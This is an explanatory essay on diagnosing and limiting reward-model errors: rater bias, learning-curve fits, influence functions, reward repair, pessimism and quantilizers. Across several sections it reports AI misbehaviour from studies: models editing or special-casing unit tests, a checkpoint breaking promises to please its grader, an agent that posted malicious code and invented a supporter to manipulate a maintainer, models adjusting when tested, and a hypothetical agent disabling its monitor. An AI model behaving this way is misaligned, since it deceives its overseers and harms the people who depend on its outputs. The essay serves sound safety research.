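The best fit is roughly 0.30 + 71/√n, with a 95% confidence interval for the constant of 0.05 to 0.44. If the standard errors were 0.04 instead of 0.03, the interval would include zero, and the data would be consistent with an exploit that disappears completely as n grows.

The interval is wide because a slower decline towards a lower constant would produce similar margins over this range. Even a curve with no constant comes within about 0.04 of all six averages, but at 10 million comparisons it predicts a margin of 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the curve with a constant. If the developer knew that the exponent b was one-half, the interval for the constant would shrink to between 0.25 and 0.35.

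The developer also collects 1,000 judgements from each group of raters. Ordinary raters choose the version with the false claim 55% of the time, which implies a lead of 0.20. Careful raters, who know that the policy can't consult sources, choose it 35% of the time, which implies a lead of −0.62. If the developer treats the careful raters' lead as the intended one, it can split the error of a reward model trained on 160,000 comparisons into a part from scarce data and a part from biased raters.

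| Part | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | 0.48 − 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| Class error | 0.30 − 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.2 to 0.3 |
| Label bias | 0.20 − (−0.62) | 0.82 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

Label bias accounts for about three-quarters of the total error of 1.10. This part comes only from the two groups of raters, so it doesn't depend on the uncertain constant. More data might remove the estimation error, but the raters would still favour the false claim. The calculation is approximate because pooled choice rates tend to understate average leads.

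### How far to trust the fitted constant

Real learning curves are often less regular than this one. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for standard classification tasks, finds that curves violate the usual assumptions more often than earlier work found. Sometimes performance gets worse for a while as data is added, and sometimes it improves slowly before it improves quickly. A formula that assumes error falls smoothly and ever more slowly can extrapolate badly from such curves.

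The constant and the exponent also affect each other. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six language models of different sizes and found that leaving out the constant changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that when several sets of parameters fit equally well, the optimization procedure determines which one the researcher reports.

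*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends repeated training runs and held-out scales as checks. In the invented example, the developer could fit the curve to the first five sample sizes and see whether it predicts the result at the sixth. That would test the curve over only one doubling of the data, so its extrapolation to unlimited data would remain largely untested.

### Changing the model, the data and the labels

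A constant above the ordinary raters' lead points to class error, but the interval will often be too wide to settle the matter. The developer can then change one thing at a time. Continuing the invented example, suppose the changes have these effects on the margin:

| Change | Margin |
|---|---|
| None (160,000 comparisons) | 0.48 |
| A reward model four times larger, with the same comparisons | 0.45 |
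| 2,000 added pairs with and without the claim, labelled by ordinary raters | 0.22 |
| The original comparisons, with careful raters relabelling those that involve such claims | −0.40 |

The larger reward model barely lowers the margin. The added pairs bring it close to the ordinary raters' lead of 0.20, so the original model could represent their preference but lacked suitable examples. Only the new labels make the margin negative, as expected if the ordinary raters are biased. A large drop with the larger model would have been harder to interpret, because larger reward models often also make better use of limited data.

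Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, come closest to running this kind of test on real reward models. They used the models to score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with reward models built on Gemma, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher and words about relationships lower.

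To test whether more preference data would close the gap between Llama and Gemma reward models, researchers trained one of each on identical samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The gap narrowed as the data grew, and they concluded that overcoming it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Switching to a different preference dataset made little difference. Both models learned from the same labels, so label bias can't explain the gap.

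Other gaps lasted longer. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. A publicly available pair of Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model. Christian and colleagues didn't fit a constant, so their results don't show whether these gaps would eventually close.

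The developer can also change the reward model's inputs. In the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues, which had no rater bias, removing inputs irrelevant to the reward, such as joint angles, greatly improved the policy for reaching a target. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs the researchers left in.

Another useful control is to test a reward model only on questions where it already scores the correct answer highest. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this, then adds a user's suggestion to the prompt. All five reward models in the study showed significant sycophancy, though the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. An inability to identify the correct answer can't explain these failures, but biased labels or poor generalization still could.

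### Tracing a preference to the training data

The training data can provide evidence before anyone collects new labels. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. A dataset can measure a preference for a trait only if the trait differs between the two responses in some pairs. If it never does, the labels contain no direct evidence about the trait, and a reward model that rewards it must have generalized from something else.

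Their method trains a small network to describe the difference between two responses using a few features, then asks a language model to name each feature. It then estimates how each feature affects the raters' choices after accounting for response length. In Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect they highlight for that dataset. But the HH-RLHF raters tended to prefer responses that avoided unethical requests.

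Movva and colleagues then relabelled the Arena examples in which this dislike of refusals favoured harmful answers. Scores on a safety benchmark rose by 37%, with no loss of overall performance. Only the labels changed, which is good evidence that they had caused the problem. The feature effects are only correlations, so a named feature may stand in for something else that raters noticed.

Influence functions trace a reward model's errors to individual comparisons by estimating how its loss on a chosen validation set would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested this on 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF after flipping some labels to favour longer or more sycophantic responses. Given one flipped and one unflipped label, the method ranked the flipped one as more harmful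 about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Other scoring methods did so about 60% of the time.

They also applied it to the original labels, using a validation set in which the preferred responses were short and helpful. People then reviewed the 100 most harmful comparisons and 100 random ones.

| Reviewers' verdict on the original label | Most harmful 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|
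| Wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Right | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The method found many more wrong labels than random checking would. But flipping every flagged label would have corrected 47 labels and introduced 38 new errors, so people still need to review each flagged label.

Influence scores could help diagnose a single exploit. If the comparisons that most increase the exploit's margin contain the exploited trait, and careful raters reverse the labels, the raters are the likely source. If those comparisons don't contain the trait, bad generalization is more likely. Min and colleagues didn't run this test, but they did simulate an expert guiding a less skilled rater, and the rater's agreement with the expert improved by about 16%. The simulated expert and rater were formulas that weighted the same quality scores differently, so the simulation leaves out experts who perceive a response differently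 from ordinary raters.

As few as 50 validation examples were enough, but the method's success rate fell to 62% when the examples came from another dataset. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses similar scores to remove noisy comparisons and cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy. Such noise is evidence of bias only if the mistakes favour the same trait.

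### Repairing a reward with targeted comparisons

If careful and ordinary raters both reject an exploit, a modest number of comparisons aimed at it may be enough to correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed a method for this called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It starts from a reward function that a person has written by hand, and repeats four steps:

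1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Ask raters to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy.
3. Learn a correction from all the comparisons collected so far.
4. Add the correction to the original reward.

The training loss discourages changes to the original reward on pairs it already ranked correctly. On pairs it ranked wrongly, the loss favours lowering the rejected behaviour's score over raising the preferred one's. This suits exploits, which usually involve scores that are too high.

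In one test, the original reward was the average speed of traffic on a motorway. The self-driving cars learned to block the entry ramp, which kept other cars out and kept the average speed high. The other tests covered pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a small grid world. After two rounds of repair, the method did better in three of the four tests than every alternative, including learning a reward entirely from comparisons. In the traffic test, it matched the best alternative.

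The simulated raters in these tests chose according to the true reward, with random noise, so the results show that targeted comparisons can repair a wrong reward when raters recognize the problem. Raters who liked the exploit would have confirmed the original error. The paper also proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless raters who judge each behaviour by how far it falls short of the best possible.

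A repair can fail under further optimization. In the insulin test, training longer against the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that scores on a fixed test set can't always show whether a fix will help. It constructs cases that have the same original reward, the same repaired reward and the same test scores, and differ only in the reference policy. The fix helps the optimized policy in some of these cases and harms it in others. A developer therefore has to optimize a policy against the repaired reward and repeat the rater test on its new outputs.

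### Why the diagnosis needs an outside standard

Without careful raters, none of the remaining tests could distinguish the Padding world from the Substance world, because both produce the same labels. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't identify a shared error, which is another reason to use outside evidence.

Careful raters are an imperfect source of this evidence. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to the preferences of an AI model that was following a written constitution. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted reward still favoured it. Telling raters what to avoid is therefore not always enough. Experts can also share ordinary raters' blind spots, so a trait that both groups accept may still reflect rater bias.

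The developer can measure the careful raters' own bias using problems with known answers. These can be programs with complete test suites or factual claims whose truth is on record, mixed in with the other items, and the developer counts how often careful raters accept the wrong ones. Suppose that in the invented example the raters accept a convincing false claim 35% of the time, and the record shows that it deserves a score two points lower. The true label bias is then 2.2 rather than 0.82. No such record exists for questions of taste or moral judgement, so the developer has to decide whose considered judgement to use as the standard.

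## Whether pessimism addresses the errors that matter for safety

Many safety researchers worry that capable systems will learn what their graders (people, reward models or programs) reward and pursue it even where it differs from what developers intend. If a grader makes the same mistake every time, the data leave little uncertainty for pessimism to act on, and better estimation only reproduces the mistake more accurately. Defenders of pessimism reply that many harmful actions are rare under the reference policy, and that pessimism penalizes rare actions most.

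### Graders that are confidently wrong

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and now heads the Alignment Research Center, made the general case against trusting graders in three Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He began by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, and put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Part of his reasoning, as Field (2026) paraphrases it in *'Sock puppets'*, is that RLHF gives a system an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures, added that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

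Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a British government safety test, then invented a supporter to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. The agent manipulated a person who was an obstacle, but the incident doesn't show which reward, if any, taught it to do so.

Before these lectures, Casper and colleagues, Lang and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues had all described how training on approval can reward misleading outputs.

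Better graders are the obvious remedy, and they can make a large difference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI graders checked a policy's answers against written criteria, and a stronger panel reviewed the credits they newly awarded. With GPT-4o-mini grading medical answers, the share of wrong credits began near 39% and rose by about 25 points during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects such remedies to help for the next few model generations, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

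Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

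| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the late checkpoint's behavior depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. Both sets of documents may also have made honesty more salient, so the gap between the copies is more informative than either rate alone.

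Pessimism cannot directly distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows the developers. The two behave identically wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so they get the same estimated reward there, with the same uncertainty, however the developers calculate the uncertainty.

### Rewards computed by programs

Programmed rewards involve no sampling of preferences. A unit test, for example, runs a piece of code and checks whether it returns the expected output. Developers know exactly how the score depends on the result, so a confidence set around this reward would contain a single function. Models still game such rewards, so scarce preference data cannot be the cause of all reward hacking.

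Reward misspecification predates language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that collected points in a boat-racing game by circling instead of finishing the race.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often language models cheat on unit tests. They altered tests from two coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification and told the models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. On two sets of tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% and 54%. It passed only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with a single altered test.

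Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. On puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Zhong and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show that training on programmed rewards caused the cheating.

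Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other by passing a stricter set of about 105 per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and about 48% of the passes that the stricter tests rejected were wrong programs. But the share of wrong programs that earned reward did not grow over 400 steps. On new tasks, the models trained with stricter tests scored only 0.2 points higher than those trained with the original tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before training. A flawed reward therefore does not always cause overoptimization, at least in small models over short runs.

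Other flawed programs do more damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training on a degraded checking program with training on the exact reward. Training on the degraded program gave lower true reward in every replication run, and the difference was significant in most of them.

This natural experiment rules out scarce preferences as the only cause of gaming, but other kinds of scarcity may still contribute. Three tests are a small sample of the inputs a program might receive, and a hundred would catch more errors. A cautious developer could treat three passes as weak evidence of correctness, but that means being uncertain about whether the test score measures the right thing, which the standard confidence set doesn't cover.

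### What a limit on rare actions guarantees

Pessimism can still protect against a mistaken grader if it keeps harmful actions rare. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers provide the simplest guarantee of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced them ahead of a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's actions, ranked by expected score. With q = 0.01, a developer could approximate one as follows:

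1. Draw 10,000 actions from the reference policy.
2. Rank them by score and keep the top 100.
3. Pick one of the 100 at random.

A quantilizer that keeps only 1% of the reference policy's probability makes each remaining action at most 100 times as likely as before. If no action has a negative cost, its average cost, which is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, is therefore at most 100 times the reference policy's. If it keeps a fraction q of the probability, the limit is 1/q times.

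The proof does not use the cost function, so the limit covers harms that raters overlook or approve of. If the reference policy takes a harmful action once in a million samples, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000. A KL limit is much weaker here, because another policy at the quantilizer's distance of 4.6 nats from the reference policy could take the harmful action about 38% of the time. Best-of-100 sampling has the same 100-fold limit as the quantilizer, because an action can be chosen only if it appears among the 100 samples.

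A smaller q gives a higher score but weakens the guarantee. In this invented example, scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the reference policy causes a 1,000-point harm once in a million samples.

| q | Average score | Highest possible average cost | Guaranteed score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.10 | 2.57 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1.00 | 2.37 |
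| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10.00 | −6.04 |

Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the score by 1.3 points and exposes the developer to a hundred times as much expected harm. To choose q well, the developer needs some idea of how much harm the reference policy does.

The guarantee offers little protection against mistakes the reference policy often makes. In the padding example, the reference policy gives the padded response half the time, so a 0.01-quantilizer always gives it. This doubles the expected cost from 0.2 to 0.4, well within the 100-fold limit.

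MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly when they act repeatedly. If a system quantilizes each of three successive decisions with q = 0.01, a harmful sequence can become a million times as likely. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions but assumes that costs are independent. Even for single decisions, quantilizing by sampling is easier than training a model to quantilize. In a comment on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one author called training a quantilizer an open problem.

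### Pessimism about the whole world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply pessimism to complete models of the world. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive after any sequence of actions. Their idealized agent works roughly like this:

1. It updates the probability of every world model using its observations.
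2. It collects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in the least favourable of these models.
4. At any step, it may hand the decision to a mentor, such as a person or a policy that developers know to be safe.

A higher threshold brings in more models and makes the agent more cautious. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently cautious agent never causes a kind of event that has not happened before. Some models match every observation so far but predict zero reward after such an event, and the agent avoids the event because it cannot rule these models out. The proof assumes that the agent's set of possible models includes them and that the agent gives them enough initial probability. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least about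 as well as its mentor, while the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

Pessimism answers part of the sceptical case. Suppose an agent could disable the software that monitors it, and its grader would mistakenly reward it for doing so. If nobody has ever disabled the monitor, the grader has never rewarded that action, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves the monitor alone.

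Pessimism can stop protecting against an event once it has happened. If the mentor disables the monitor once and the grader rewards that action, the models that predicted zero reward for it become improbable. Collecting new labels on an optimized policy's outputs carries the same risk, because biased raters may approve a new exploit.

Nobody can run Cohen and Hutter's agent on a realistic problem, because it would have to evaluate an enormous set of world models. The theorem shows what caution could achieve in principle, but practical methods need a much smaller uncertainty set.

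### Allowing for biased raters

Developers could widen the uncertainty set to include rewards that raters' choices systematically deviate from. The set would then remain wide even with unlimited comparisons, and its usefulness would depend on what developers are willing to assume about the raters' bias.

Pessimism is useless without some assumption about the errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a fixed checking program that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. As in the two-world argument, the training record would look the same whichever accepted responses were wrong. A pessimist who considers all these possibilities must include the one in which every accepted response is wrong. Every policy then has a worst-case accuracy of zero, so pessimism gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

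Moya and colleagues prove that no correction based only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. The result covers penalties that keep the policy close to where it started. They propose auditing some accepted responses for true correctness, with each audit ruling out the possibilities that contradict it. In an experiment with a language model, accuracy fell as the program's reward rose, and a correction based on audits reversed the fall.

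Without audits, developers can assume a limit on how much bias distorts any reward gap. Suppose each prompt has an alternative to the reference policy's usual answer. With unlimited comparisons, the estimated reward of the alternative is 0 to 2 points higher, with every lead in that range equally likely. A pessimistic policy switches to the alternative only when this lead exceeds the assumed limit on bias.

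| Assumed limit on bias | Average gain if raters are unbiased | Average gain if raters overrate every alternative by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

When the raters are biased, the correct limit of 0.8 raises the average gain from 0.20 to 0.36. If they are unbiased, the same limit loses 16% of the possible gain. A limit twice as large as necessary loses 64% of the possible gain with unbiased raters, and with biased raters the average gain is no higher than if the bias were ignored.

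Developers who know which trait misleads raters can give up less improvement. If they allow for bias only towards longer answers, training can still make any clear improvement that adds no length. This protects only against the traits they allow for. A fixed limit on the assumed bias can also become too small during training if the policy learns to write more persuasive answers, as Wen and colleagues' results suggest it might.

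Another option is to assume a limit on how much the reward overrates the reference policy's responses on average, and to allow any pattern of errors within that limit. For any new policy, the worst pattern puts all the error on the response whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor. The policy's average reward can then be too high by that limit times this factor. A quantilizer caps the factor at 1/q, and Taylor showed that it is optimal among policies with this protection against unknown costs. A quantilizer is therefore a pessimistic policy whose uncertainty set includes biased raters. The earlier error-transfer inequality uses the same reasoning.

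According to *explained simply quantilizers*, this approach makes sense when developers can easily specify a policy they know to be safe and know nothing about the costs except that none is negative. Developers then need to know that the reference policy seldom does harm, instead of having to know what raters get wrong.

### Whether dangerous exploits are rare

Some exploits are rare before optimization. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) looked for 14 known tricks for fooling AI judges, such as answering a mathematics problem with a single bracket. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from their starting policy used one. At that rate, a 0.01-quantilizer could use these tricks in at most 1.1% of its responses.

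Training the unmodified policy for 300 steps produced no exploitation. The researchers then made the tricks more common by adding them to the fine-tuning data, where each trick appeared in 0.3% to 4% of the examples. After this change, the policy exploited the judge in 12 of 33 runs, all on hard problems. In each of those 12 runs, the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the rate at which the starting policy used the trick multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. Six more runs with only two tricks each gave the same result. Rarity therefore helped determine what the policy exploited, as defenders of pessimism would expect.

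But an exploit that is rare at first can still spread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and noted when cheating reached at least half of a policy's attempts. Some policies that rarely cheated at first reached that level quickly, while others with a higher initial rate took longer. The learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing.

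The two results are compatible because Lyu and colleagues predicted which exploit would take hold first within a run, while Deng and colleagues compared when cheating took over across different training setups. Neither study tested a pessimistic method. Together they suggest that training must explicitly limit how common a rare exploit can become, because ordinary reinforcement learning may amplify it.

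Long tasks make rarity harder to judge. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps and optimization doubles the probability of each. No single step looks unusual, but the whole plan becomes about a million times as likely. A limit on complete sequences would prevent this, but it would also hold back useful projects that the reference policy almost never completes, which are often the reason for training a more capable system. The more developers want behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows, the more useful behaviour such a limit would prevent.

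### Whether the reference policy is safe

A guarantee relative to the reference policy offers little protection if that policy already does harm. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer is guaranteed to take harmful actions at most 100 times as often as the reference policy, so the guarantee rules nothing out once the reference policy takes them 1% of the time. In Zhang's experiment, the untrained models already produced the wrong programs, so a penalty on unfamiliar responses would have done little to prevent them. GPT-5's 76% cheating rate was measured under unusual conditions, but if developers used such a model as the reference policy on similar tasks, cheating would be its ordinary behaviour.

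Reference policies can also inherit exploits from their training data. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a behaviour present in about 1% of the fine-tuning examples resurfaced during reinforcement learning. An exploit rare in one generation of models can therefore be common in the reference policy for the next, if developers train on the earlier models' outputs without filtering them. A model like the late o3 checkpoint would be a particularly poor reference, since staying close to it would preserve its tendency to side with the grader.

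Checking that a reference policy is safe takes a lot of evidence. To keep a harmful action below one in 10,000 with q = 0.01, developers need the reference policy to take it less than once in a million samples. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about three million independent samples with no instance of the action, and someone has to be able to recognize the harm if it occurs. The samples must also reflect how the model behaves in use. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano, in the last of the Toronto lectures, said AI systems can become aware of being tested and already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for. Even three million samples without harm might not show how such a system behaves outside the test.
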